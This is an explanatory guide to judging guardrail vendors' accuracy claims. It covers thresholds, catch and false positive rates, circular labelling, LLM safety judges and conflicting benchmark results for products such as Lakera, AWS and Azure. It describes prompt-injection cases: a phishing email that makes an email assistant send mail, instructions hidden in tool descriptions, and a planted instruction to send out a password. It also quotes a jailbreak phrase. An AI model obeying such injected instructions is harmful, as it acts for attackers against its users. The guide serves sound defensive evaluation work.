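# How to assess the safety claims that AI guardrail vendors make about their own products

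## What is an AI guardrail, and what do its vendors claim?

An AI guardrail is a product or component that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks, alters or flags those it classifies as unsafe. Companies put guardrails around chatbots and around agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools such as an email account or a payment service. A guardrail sits outside the language model and leaves it unchanged, so a company can buy the guardrail and the model from different suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft sell guardrails with their cloud services, and specialist security firms also sell them.

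Guardrails exist partly because people can get around a language model's safety training with specially written prompts, which is called jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions where an AI system will read them, so that the system will follow them. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that can read a user's inbox and send mail. One line of plain English in a phishing email can make the assistant send messages on the attacker's behalf.

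Buyers can find plenty of figures on how often a guardrail stops such an attack, but many come from companies that sell guardrails. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compares 33 guardrails and general-purpose language models doing the same job, describes the existing benchmarks as "often vendor-biased". Knowing what a guardrail does with each item it checks and what the percentages measure helps show where bias could enter.

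### From item to verdict

Microsoft says the guardrails in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, can inspect an item at four points. With the email assistant, the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail (user input), the assistant requests the messages from the mail program (tool call), the messages come back (tool response), and the assistant writes its summary (output). The attacker's hidden instruction arrives with the tool response, so a guardrail that scans only what the user types will miss it, no matter how good its detector is. Check Point's *Introduction to AI Agent Security* adds that instructions can also be hidden in the written descriptions an agent uses to learn what its tools do.

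At each of these points a detector examines the item. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, an academic survey of defences against jailbreaks, sort detectors into three kinds:

- Pattern rules look for fixed words or for strings of a given shape, such as a phone number. They run fast and anyone can see why they fired, but they fail on wording that nobody anticipated.
- Trained classifiers are statistical models that have learned from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. They cope better with new phrasings and need a good deal of training data.
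- A language model used as a judge reads the item and decides whether it is harmful. One such system, SelfDefend, first summarises what the user is after and then rules on that. Judges of this kind can explain their verdicts, at a higher cost in computing.

When Waibl and colleagues timed jailbreak detection, the median general-purpose model took up to 37 times as long as the median specialised detector. Many products combine methods. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells a guardrail whose manual, *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, describes both exact-match word lists and probabilistic detection of personal data.

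The detector usually produces a score, either a number between 0 and 1 or a band such as "medium confidence". The guardrail compares this score with a threshold and flags anything above it. Customers can often move the threshold. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls this setting "filter strength". At low strength, the filter blocks only content that it rates harmful with high confidence, while at high strength it also blocks content that it rates harmful with low confidence. Language-model judges are harder to adjust in this way because, as *TWGuard* (2026) points out, they output a verdict in words with a fixed threshold behind it.

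The guardrail may then let the item through, replace the answer with a stock refusal, mask part of it (such as a card number), or only attach a warning. Check Point leaves the response to the customer's own application, which can block the interaction or log it for later review. So a guardrail that detects 95% of attacks doesn't necessarily stop 95% of them, because the customer's settings determine what happens after detection.

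### Four outcomes and the rates they give

To test a guardrail, testers run it on items already labeled as attacks or harmless, then count four outcomes: attacks caught, attacks missed, harmless items blocked and harmless items allowed. Suppose a test has 1,000 attacks, of which the guardrail catches 900, and 1,000 harmless items, of which it blocks 50.

| | Guardrail flags it | Guardrail passes it |
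|---|---|---|
| Attack | 900 true positives | 100 false negatives |
| Harmless item | 50 false positives | 950 true negatives |

Three rates follow:

- Catch rate (also recall, sensitivity or detection rate) = true positives ÷ all attacks = 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%.
- False positive rate = false positives ÷ all harmless items = 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%.
- Positive predictive value (also precision) = true positives ÷ everything flagged = 900 ÷ 950 = about 94.7%.

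The catch rate is calculated only from attacks, and the false positive rate only from harmless items. Positive predictive value is calculated from both, so it depends on how common attacks are in the test and falls steeply in real traffic where attacks are rare.

Vendors also often report "accuracy", the share of all items that the guardrail got right. In this example, it is 1,850 out of 2,000, or 92.5%. A second guardrail that caught only 850 of the attacks but blocked no harmless items would have the same accuracy, even though it would miss 150 attacks while the first missed 100 and blocked 50 harmless items.

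### What moving the threshold does

The 90% and the 5% describe the guardrail at one threshold. With the same detector and the same 2,000 items, other settings might give:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 970 (97%) | 200 (20%) |
| Middle | 900 (90%) | 50 (5%) |
| High | 700 (70%) | 5 (0.5%) |

A seller could truthfully advertise that this product "catches 97% of attacks" and has "only 0.5% false positives", even though no customer could get both at once. A guardrail that blocks everything would have a perfect catch rate.

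Real products' catch rates and false positive rates vary nearly as widely. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) reports results for six prompt-injection detectors, one of them made by Alice, the company behind the report. A free model from the firm Deepset caught the most attacks, 95.5%, but also flagged 77% of the harmless prompts. Microsoft's Azure detector had the lowest false positive rate, 2.8%, but caught only 27.3% of attacks. The security firm NeuralTrust ran the same texts through Azure's toxicity filter at three severity settings. The filter caught 84.0% of the toxic texts at the first setting, 26.9% at the second and 3.6% at the third, so the test gives no single catch rate for it.

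The name of a setting doesn't reliably show how much it blocks. AWS uses "strictest" for the setting that blocks most, while NeuralTrust uses "strict" for the one that blocks least, because it requires the most confidence before flagging. Microsoft labels one level "least restrictive", although by its own description that level flags the most, covering everything from low severity upwards.

Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by using the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) prefers it for comparing detectors whose thresholds were set by different procedures, since gaps in their catch rates "may reflect threshold placement rather than model capability". But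 customers have to choose a threshold, usually one that produces few false alarms, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that the detectors with the best overall ranking were not always the best at such thresholds.

Goehausen and Sousa, who were testing their own detector, say published results are hard to compare when evaluators choose a new threshold for each test set or don't disclose the threshold they used. Choosing a new threshold each time produces good results that no customer could reproduce with one setting. They instead chose a single threshold to keep false positives at or below 1%, and applied it to all 16 of their test sets.

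### Three claims from vendors

Lakera's *AI Agent Security Data Sheet*, from 2026, advertises "99.8% Detection Accuracy" and "<0.5% False Positives". It doesn't describe a test or define "detection accuracy", which could mean the catch rate or the share of all items judged correctly. When the security company Check Point (2025) announced that it was buying Lakera, it gave the detection rate as "above 98 percent" and also put false positives below 0.5%. The product may have improved in between, or the test or measure may have changed. Check Point also updates the detection models in its hosted service daily, so even a careful figure describes a version that customers may no longer be running.

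Lakera's guide for prospective buyers describes sensitivity levels from L1 (lenient) to L4 (strict) and advises against evaluating the product on "the default strictest policy". Waibl and colleagues tested that default and measured 95.3% detection on jailbreaks and a false positive rate of 81.9% on harmless requests wrapped in the style of a jailbreak. This shows that a published false positive rate gives buyers almost no idea what to expect without the setting and a description of the harmless traffic. It doesn't refute the data sheet's "<0.5%", which may well come from a different setting. The harmless requests were also unusually provocative, and a vendor might dispute that they were harmless at all.

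On its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* product page, AWS says the product helps customers "block up to 88% of harmful multi modal content", meaning text and images. In a blog post, AWS says it detects such content "with up to 88% accuracy". The first figure is a catch rate, the share of harmful items blocked, while accuracy is a weighted average of the catch rate and the share of harmless items allowed through. If both figures come from one test, either the test contained no harmless items and so could not measure false positives, or the filter wrongly blocked 12% of the harmless items, which is a high rate. More likely, AWS's marketing used the terms loosely. "Up to" also makes the figure a maximum over conditions that AWS does not list.

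NeuralTrust provides much more detail. It reports that its jailbreak detector has a 92.0% catch rate and a 2.3% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85, and it gives both rates at two other thresholds. It describes the test set (21,600 prompts, half of them attacks, in nine languages), dates the run to July 2026 and breaks the results down by type of attack, including one type with a catch rate of only 75%. It also acknowledges a "home-field advantage" because it based the test on its own classification of attacks.

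| | Lakera | AWS | NeuralTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 99.8% "detection accuracy", under 0.5% false positives | "up to 88%" of harmful content blocked | 92.0% caught, 2.3% false positives |
| Test set | Not stated | Not stated | Described; built by the seller |
| Who labelled it | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Threshold | Not stated | Not stated | 0.85, with two alternatives |
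| Product version | Not stated | Not stated | Model name and month of test |
| Harmless traffic | Not described | No false positive rate | 10,800 prompts across five industries |

Even the fullest of the three needs checking against its own numbers. NeuralTrust says it beats Amazon's guardrail by 18 percentage points "at matched false-positive rates", but the rates in its results don't match. The Amazon product caught 74.1% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.0%, while NeuralTrust's caught 92.0% with a rate of 2.3%. On 10,800 harmless prompts, NeuralTrust would wrongly flag about 250 and Amazon at most five. NeuralTrust may still have the better detector, but the published comparison cannot establish that. Readers can see the mismatch only because NeuralTrust published the figures.

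Relative claims leave out even more. Lakera announced that a new moderation model had "60% fewer false positives" on an internal benchmark. That could mean a fall from 5% to 2% or from 50% to 20%.

### Who produces the evidence

Vendors know their products best and can test them cheaply, but good scores also help them sell. This incentive can skew results even when no one cheats, because vendors choose the test items, the threshold and the settings for rival products. Waibl and colleagues note that the AI Guardrails Index, a public ranking of 24 systems, comes from a guardrail vendor whose own products rank first in most categories. Rival vendors' tests also disagree with each other about the same products. Vendors also publicise favourable results from outside tests. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, for example, reports on a test that researchers at the European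 Commission built. The test is outside evidence, but a company that had come tenth would have had little reason to write the article, so a buyer who learns of outside tests through vendors will mostly hear about good results.

A laboratory that a vendor pays to test its product has a reason to please the vendor, because it would like to be hired again. Even if its work is honest, it may answer only the question the vendor chose. A laboratory that funds its own tests has no such client to please, but it still has to support itself, whether by selling reports, attracting attention or offering other services to the firms it ranks.

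Academics gain publications, citations and grants. These incentives favour new or surprising findings, but a buyer often needs last year's test repeated on this year's version. Waibl and colleagues had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and declare no competing interests. Other research papers may not be independent of the product they test. Goehausen and Sousa, for example, studied their own detector.

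Mindgard, a security vendor, warns that headline accuracy of "95–98% or higher" means little until the buyer knows which attacks the test included and whether it counted false positives. The advice is sound, but Mindgard and other firms with different security products to sell also benefit when buyers doubt guardrails.

The buyer is the only party harmed by both kinds of error, missed attacks and blocked customers, and so gains most from an accurate assessment. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* computes catch rate and precision on any labelled data the user supplies, and AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" in which the guardrail records its verdicts without acting on them. However, buyers tend to lack labelled data and time. Lakera's guide recommends that buyers test on their own representative data. It also offers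 them evaluation datasets and help from Lakera's experts in picking the policy, so a buyer who accepts both offers is testing the product on the vendor's data, at a setting the vendor helped to choose.

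## Who decided which answers in the test were right?

A tester must already know that a test item is an attack before counting it as caught or missed. The procedure for deciding which items are attacks is called the reference standard, and its mistakes carry over into every rate calculated from the test. Lakera, AWS and NeuralTrust all publish figures without stating who labelled the test items.

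Some labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the product, such as those of a tired annotator. A circular oracle is more dangerous. This is a reference standard that depends on the product under test or shares its blind spots, so that agreement between the two is built in. ("Oracle" is the software tester's word for whatever decides whether a program's output is correct.)

### How shared blind spots raise the score

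Suppose a test contains 1,000 real attacks and a guardrail catches 800 of them, so its true catch rate is 80%. The labeller recognises those 800 as attacks but labels 150 of the 200 missed attacks as harmless. The tester therefore counts only 850 attacks and reports a catch rate of 94% (800 out of 850).

This labeller is fairly good, since it recognised 85% of the attacks. Another labeller that also recognises 85%, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the guardrail's, would recognise about 680 of the 800 caught attacks and 170 of the 200 missed ones. The measured catch rate would then be 680/850, which is the true 80%. So to defend its labels, a vendor has to show both that the labeller is accurate and that it doesn't fail on the same items as the product.

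In general, let *s* be the true catch rate, *a* the share of caught attacks that the labeller recognises, and *b* the share of missed attacks that it recognises. Then:

measured catch rate = *s·a* ÷ (*s·a* + (1 − *s*)·*b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal they cancel out. If the labeller recognises everything the guardrail caught (*a* = 1) and the true catch rate is 80%, the result depends on *b*:

| Missed attacks that the labeller recognises | Measured catch rate |
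|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 75% | 84% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 25% | 94% |
| 0% | 100% |

The labeller's mistakes also lower the measured false positive rate. Say the test also has 1,000 harmless items and the guardrail wrongly flags 50 of them, or 5%. If the labeller also mistakes 40 of those 50 for attacks, they count as correct detections. The "harmless" group loses those 40 items and gains the 150 unrecognised attacks, so the measured false positive rate drops to 10 out of 1,110, or 0.9%. A larger test labelled the same way would have the same error.

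Wrong labels can also unfairly lower a vendor's score. If a labeller calls a harmless item an attack and the guardrail correctly lets it through, the tester records a miss. The test therefore can't show that a guardrail is more accurate than its labeller.

### Where circularity comes from

The crudest circular test treats the product's own decisions as the right answers. If a vendor takes its test "attacks" from the log of prompts its guardrail blocked, the guardrail will catch nearly all of them, no matter how bad it is.

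Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, measured what happens when a language model grades search systems that rely on it. They took systems entered in a public evaluation and re-sorted their results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to judge whether a document is relevant. When Umbrela then graded the re-sorted results, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but human assessors' judgments put the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. The re-sorting had improved the results by human standards, so Umbrela was useful as a component, but it couldn't reliably grade systems that contained it. A guardrail vendor's test would have the same flaw if its product passed difficult prompts to a language model and the same model labelled the test.

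Using another model to label the test helps only so much, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those related to it. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even across companies, so a vendor can't avoid shared errors by choosing the best model on the market.

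Changing the type of model may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with classifier-like judges that return only probabilities. The language models repeated 96.0% of the mistakes that one such classifier was most confident about, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. None of these three experiments graded guardrails, and Rao and Callison-Burch point out that noise in the human labels could explain part of the pattern they saw. But the results are a reason to expect a vendor to show that its labelling model is independent of its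 product.

A test can be circular even if no model labelled it. A team has to decide, for example, whether a user who types "pretend you have no rules" is attacking the system or playing. It trains its detector on that decision and labels its test the same way. Each label may be right by the team's definition, but the test can't show whether customers would classify the same prompts differently. NeuralTrust was referring to this problem when it admitted to a "home-field advantage". It also arises when one language model writes and labels both the training and test examples.

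### Relabelling or dropping the disputed items

Medical researchers call it incorporation bias when a test's own result helps decide who is ill. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns against it in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which advises companies seeking approval for diagnostic products. The guidance defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, applied without considering the new test's outcome. This definition comes from STARD, a set of reporting rules for diagnostic studies.

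The FDA singles out a form of bias called discrepant resolution. Investigators compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, recheck only the disagreements with a better method, and correct the older test's results wherever the better method contradicts them. In the FDA's example, the two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. The better method agrees with the new test in eight of the nine disagreements. After the corrections, agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%.

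But nobody checked the 211 results on which the two tests agreed. In the example, both tests are wrong on seven of these, including six for patients who have the disease. The new test detects 44 of the 51 patients with the disease, or 86.3%, but its sensitivity calculated from the corrected results would be 45 out of 46, or 98%. Checking only the disagreements can raise the apparent agreement but never lower it, and the FDA notes that even settling them by coin flip would raise it.

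A guardrail vendor may run its product on a test, review the apparent misses and false alarms, and correct the labels it finds to be wrong. Each correction may be justified, since public test sets do contain errors. But the vendor has looked only for errors that lowered its product's score, so those that raised it remain.

Independent laboratories face a milder version of this problem. After one malware test described in AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test*, vendors disputed 38 samples and the laboratory accepted 25 of the disputes. A vendor has little reason to dispute a sample that its product got right. AV-Comparatives limits this bias by investigating each dispute itself, and it reports that the disputes didn't affect the rankings.

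Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* argues, from experience with AI fact checkers, that the reference answers used to evaluate complex AI must remain open to revision. Revising labels is compatible with the FDA's advice if reviewers also examine items on which the product and the label agree. The FDA says that investigators can get unbiased estimates only if they settle disagreements with a true reference standard and apply that standard to at least some of the agreed cases.

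Some testers drop items whose labels are disputed. Suppose labellers agree that 940 items are attacks and disagree about another 60. The guardrail flags 890 of the 940 but only 15 of the 60. Its catch rate is 94.7% if the tester drops the disputed items and 90.5% if the tester counts them as attacks. Disputed items tend to be ambiguous, which also makes them hard for the product to classify. The FDA gives advice on a related problem, in which a new diagnostic test gives no clear answer. It advises against discarding those results and suggests calculating performance twice, counting them once as positive and once as negative. A guardrail tester could do the same with disputed labels, and the gap between the two figures would show how much the catch rate depends on them.

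When no sound reference standard exists, the FDA recommends that companies not use the words "sensitivity" and "specificity". It recommends that they do the same arithmetic but call the results positive and negative percent agreement, and state what the test was compared with. Two tests can agree and both be wrong, and when they disagree, the new one may be better. Agreement also changes with the mix of patients. In another FDA example, quadrupling the number of healthy patients cut positive agreement from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither test had changed.

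The guidance's wording would make many guardrail claims more honest, though it doesn't cover guardrails and isn't binding even on makers of medical tests. A buyer learns much more about the evidence from "flags 94% of the prompts that a certain language model labels as attacks" than from "catches 94% of attacks".

### What happened when antivirus products labelled the tests

Antivirus testers once relied heavily on the products' own verdicts to decide which files were malicious. According to *On the way to better testing*, a Securelist article from the antivirus company Kaspersky, some tests used hundreds of thousands of files, far more than testers could check by hand. They judged the rest by where each file came from and how many products flagged it. A product that correctly passed a clean file would then look bad if its rivals had flagged it, which gave vendors a reason to copy each other.

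To demonstrate this, Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, programmed its own product to flag ten of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies' products were flagging the ten files. A German computer magazine had earlier tried the same with one clean file, and some months later more than 20 scanners were flagging it.

Kaspersky had an interest in showing that others copied its work, and its experiment doesn't prove that every matching verdict was a copy. Its article gives no figure for the ten files Kaspersky didn't flag, which would have shown how often other products flagged such files on their own. In WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), the rival company ESET objected that several vendors had flagged only one or two files and that aggressive automatic rules could explain some of the matches. ESET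 put the real blame on testers who didn't validate their samples, and mentioned a test that treated a file as malicious if four or more scanners flagged it. An analyst from each company then co-wrote Securelist's *Cascading false positives*. They agreed that false detections spreading between vendors seriously bias comparative tests, and that testers should prefer small sets of properly validated samples.

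Later academic work supports the suspicion of copying. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes a study in which researchers re-scanned 14,000 malware samples daily for over a year and recorded when each product changed its verdict. They identified five groups of highly correlated products and concluded that copying was widespread.

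Products can also agree for more innocent reasons. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware datasets, lists 11 products that use the same BitDefender detection engine to varying degrees. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus verdicts to name malware families, therefore counts matching answers from related products as one vote. Guardrails can be related similarly if their makers start from the same open model or the same public training data. If a tester labels a prompt as an attack because four out of five guardrails flag it, those four flags may amount to only one independent result.

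### How reliable are language models as safety graders?

Many testers now use a language model to do the labelling because human labellers are slow and expensive. Published figures on how well this works range from excellent to little better than chance, and much of the difference comes from what the model is grading.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports strong agreement between its model judge and a person who labelled 185 chatbot responses without seeing the judge's answers. On whether a response gave useful help with something harmful, their Cohen's kappa was 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Two model judges in the paper agreed on 95.2% of responses, but with a kappa of only 0.67. Most responses were safe, so two judges who nearly always answered "safe" would often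 agree even if they read nothing. Together, the 95.2% agreement and the kappa of 0.67 imply that chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models whether chatbot responses were safe. They report Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two judges. For responses in English:

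| Type of request | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, crime and similar | 92% | 0.60 |
| Advice in regulated fields and automated decisions | 74% | −0.04 |

In the second category, the judges agreed no more than chance would predict. One marked most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while others marked them safe. The judges applied different definitions of "unsafe", and a better model wouldn't settle which definition to use. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels for comparison, so their figures show how much the judges differed but not which one was right.

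*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four open models with jailbreaks and other methods, then compared people's ratings of the outputs with those of four automated judges. Two of the judges, Aegis-Guard and LlamaGuard-3, are guardrail models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges averaged only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Taking a vote among them did not help. Three of the judges had overall accuracy between 51% and 59%, but their accuracy fell to between 17% and 30% on items that all the other judges got wrong. For some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

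Those results probably understate how well judges do in ordinary use. The researchers asked people to label only outputs that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The judges were also older models. But guardrail tests contain a lot of adversarial text, and a judge's high agreement with people on ordinary chatbot replies is weak evidence that it can label adversarial text correctly.

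The choice of judge can greatly change a result. *MultiBreak* (2026), a test built on multi-turn jailbreaks, graded the same attacks with two recent guard models, and the reported success rates differed by around 30% for two of the attacked models. A vendor could improve its score without changing the product by trying several judges and publishing the most favourable result.

### A careful procedure and its cost

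AWS's *The state of AI for security* gives one of the more detailed published accounts of labelling at scale. It introduces the Deception Benchmark, which tests whether language models can tell vulnerable code from code that looks risky but is safe. Many of the items are of the second kind, so the benchmark poses a similar problem to a guardrail test, although it doesn't test guardrails itself.

Several reviewers examined each label without seeing each other's answers or the reasoning behind the original label. An adjudication step then weighed that reasoning against any challenge, and people reviewed whatever remained unresolved. AWS repeated the process until reviewers contested fewer than 3% of the scored samples. It moved samples with disputed labels to an unscored pool and never relabeled them, so a dispute could remove a sample but couldn't add a new wrong label to the test. This avoids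 discrepant resolution, since no label changes in response to a model's answer.

The scored test leaves out the items on which careful reviewers disagree. AWS scores 9,695 of the 14,822 samples and mixes in the other 5,127 without scoring them, partly to make the benchmark harder to game. AWS doesn't say in its announcement how many of the 5,127 were disputed. A few hundred would probably have little effect on the scores, but if most were disputed, the benchmark covers only cases where the answer is clear.

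AWS also excluded samples that models could easily classify, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*. Selecting for difficulty also selects for labelling mistakes, because models that answer a mislabelled item correctly are marked wrong, which makes the item look difficult. The later audit is therefore essential.

People reviewed 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no label errors. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a modest number of mistakes. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a check of 100 would still find none about 37% of the time. AWS keeps the labels secret to stop anyone training on them, so outsiders can't repeat the check. The results show no sign of favouring the company's own product. With a direct prompt, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite model flagged 89.2% of the safe code as vulnerable.

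### Labels that don't depend on the product

The simplest protection is to fix the labels before the product runs and keep a dated copy. If a tester plants the attacks itself, it knows which items contain them. For other items, the labellers should work from a written definition of an attack and shouldn't see the guardrail's verdict or score. At least two people should label each item independently, and the tester should publish their raw agreement together with kappa or alpha, since either figure alone can be misleading. The tester should also report disputed items separately and show the results with them counted first as attacks and then as non-attacks.

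A tester that can't do this for every item can still use models for most of the labelling. Dietz and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several models and excluding any related to the system under test. Because unrelated models also share many errors, people should check a random sample of the labels, including those that match the product's verdict. Suppose the test of the guardrail with a true catch rate of 80% also had 1,000 harmless items, of which the guardrail passed 950, and the labeller got all 1,000 right. The guardrail and the labeller would then both classify 1,100 items as harmless, including 150 attacks that a check of only their disagreements would miss. A person who checked 200 of the 1,100 at random would find about 27 attacks. That implies roughly 150 in all, which lowers the estimated catch rate from 94% to 80%.

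For some attacks, testers can check what happened instead of relying on labels. To test a guardrail around an email assistant, a tester could put a fake password in the mailbox, plant an instruction to send it to an outside address, and watch the outgoing mail. The tester can see whether the password was sent, so a blind spot shared by the guardrail and the labeler can't affect the result. The tester should first run each attack with the guardrail switched off, because a model that ignores the planted instruction would otherwise make the guardrail look effective.

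False positives are harder to confirm than successful attacks. AWS notes that a working exploit proves a vulnerability is real, but nothing comparable proves that code is safe. A guardrail tester can measure whether the assistant still completes ordinary tasks, which catches the false alarms that interfere with them. Harmful speech is harder still to assess, because the harm is often in the text itself and someone has to judge it.

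## Who chose the test cases, and how far does that move the score?

In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their company's product, DKnownAI Guard, with three competitors. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails caught 87.2% of the attacks in that test, but catches only 5.7% on a public leaderboard run by another vendor, GuardionAI. Microsoft's Azure filters scored 83.9% in the first test and 27.9% in the second.

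The vendors' wish to win probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because two consultancies also got very different results. In *Inside AI Guardrails*, Sendín (2026) tested four products on about 80,000 Dutch prompts for the consultancy ML6, and Amazon's caught 32.7% of the harmful ones. (Cisco's product came first, and Sendín's biography lists work with Cisco.) The other consultancy, Wavestone, reports in *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's guardrails each blocked 95% to 97% of the prompts from an automated attack tool.

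| Test | AWS catch rate | Azure catch rate | False positive rates (AWS, Azure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavestone | 95–97% | 95–97% | Not given for this test |
| Li and colleagues | 87.2% | 83.9% | 10.2%, 14.5% |
| NeuralTrust (jailbreaks) | 74.1% | 33.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Johnston, for Alice | 46.3% | 27.3% | 9.8%, 2.8% |
| Sendín | 32.7% | 63.8% | 6.9%, 10.9% |
| GuardionAI | 5.7% | 27.9% | 0.3%, 2.4% |

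Amazon's product does better in three of the tests and Microsoft's in two, so this table would not help a buyer choose between them.

### What could move one product from 87% to 6%

NeuralTrust's results are the most helpful here because they separate the effect of the attack mix from the effect of the threshold. At a fixed threshold, AWS caught 98% of attempts to extract the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to the model) but only 40% of the type that NeuralTrust calls structured payloads. Azure ranged from 70% on one type to zero on another. When the attacks stayed the same, changing AWS's threshold lowered its overall catch rate from 74.1% to 67.0% and then to 44.8%. A tester could therefore shift AWS's score by 58 points through the mix of attacks, or by 29 points through the threshold, without mislabelling anything.

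The DKnownAI and GuardionAI tests also counted different things. Li and colleagues included requests for hateful, violent or pornographic content, and counted a block by any of AWS's content filters. GuardionAI switched on only the filters for prompt injection and jailbreaks. Some of the attacks in its test also develop over several messages, and a guardrail that receives only the last one may have little to detect. GuardionAI doesn't explain how much of each conversation it submitted.

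The choice of languages may also affect the score. GuardionAI says its benchmark covers several languages but doesn't list them. In Johnston's results, AWS had an F1 score of 0.382 in French and 0.011 in Chinese. F1 is twice the product of the catch rate and the positive predictive value, divided by their sum.

Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much each of these differences contributed. GuardionAI doesn't publish the test date, the number of items or who labelled them, and it gives the settings only as "medium to medium-high". Li and colleagues give the number of items but not the strength setting they used for AWS's filters.

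GuardionAI ranks products by F1, which is a poor choice for this test. The rates it publishes for its own product imply that about 59% of the items were attacks. A guardrail that blocked everything would therefore have an F1 of about 74%, enough for second place and far ahead of Azure's 43.0%. GuardionAI's own product came first with 86.3%. It caught 84.6% of attacks but also flagged 16.3% of the harmless items, while AWS flagged 0.3% of them. AWS would presumably have caught more attacks at a setting that allowed it fifty times as many false alarms, but GuardionAI gives no results for such a setting. GuardionAI's *Runtime Guardrail & LLM Security Benchmark* nevertheless calls the company's benchmarks "independent".

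### The DKnownAI comparison in detail

Li and colleagues disclose much more, so readers can check their conclusions. They drew 1,018 items at random from eight public datasets of attacks or harmful requests, so every item came labelled as malicious. Reviewers at the company then checked each one and relabelled 166 as harmless, judging that these posed no real threat in a business setting. That left 852 attacks. The team sent all 1,018 items to the four products and counted the verdicts.

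The paper gives no margins of error, but its counts are enough to calculate them. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* items, Wilson's formula gives the 95% confidence interval as:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

| Product | Attacks caught, of 852 | 95% interval | Harmless items passed, of 166 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 95.0–97.5% | 150 (90.4%) | 84.9–94.0% |
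| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 93.7–96.5% | 145 (87.3%) | 81.4–91.6% |
| AWS | 743 (87.2%) | 84.8–89.3% | 149 (89.8%) | 84.2–93.5% |
| Azure | 715 (83.9%) | 81.3–86.2% | 142 (85.5%) | 79.4–90.1% |

Li and colleagues report that DKnownAI Guard ranks first in true negative rate, the share of harmless items a guardrail lets through. It let through 150 harmless items, and AWS let through 149. The two could have tied if one reviewer had changed one label, and the intervals around their rates overlap almost entirely.

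DKnownAI Guard caught ten more items than Lakera. That lead is unlikely to be luck if Lakera missed everything DKnownAI Guard missed plus ten more, but it could easily be chance if the two products mostly missed different items. The paper gives only totals, so readers can't tell which is true. DKnownAI Guard's catch-rate lead over AWS and Azure is much too large to be luck in drawing the sample. But the intervals cover only that kind of luck, and a different choice of datasets could move the scores much further.

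The test contains no ordinary traffic, such as a customer asking about a late delivery. Each of the 166 harmless items came from a collection of attacks, and someone had once labelled it malicious. Medical researchers call this kind of mismatch between test cases and real ones spectrum bias. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline items produce many more false alarms than ordinary text. Yet they conclude that even the best guardrail wrongly blocks about 10% of "benign data", and their test can't show that this rate holds for the messages customers actually send.

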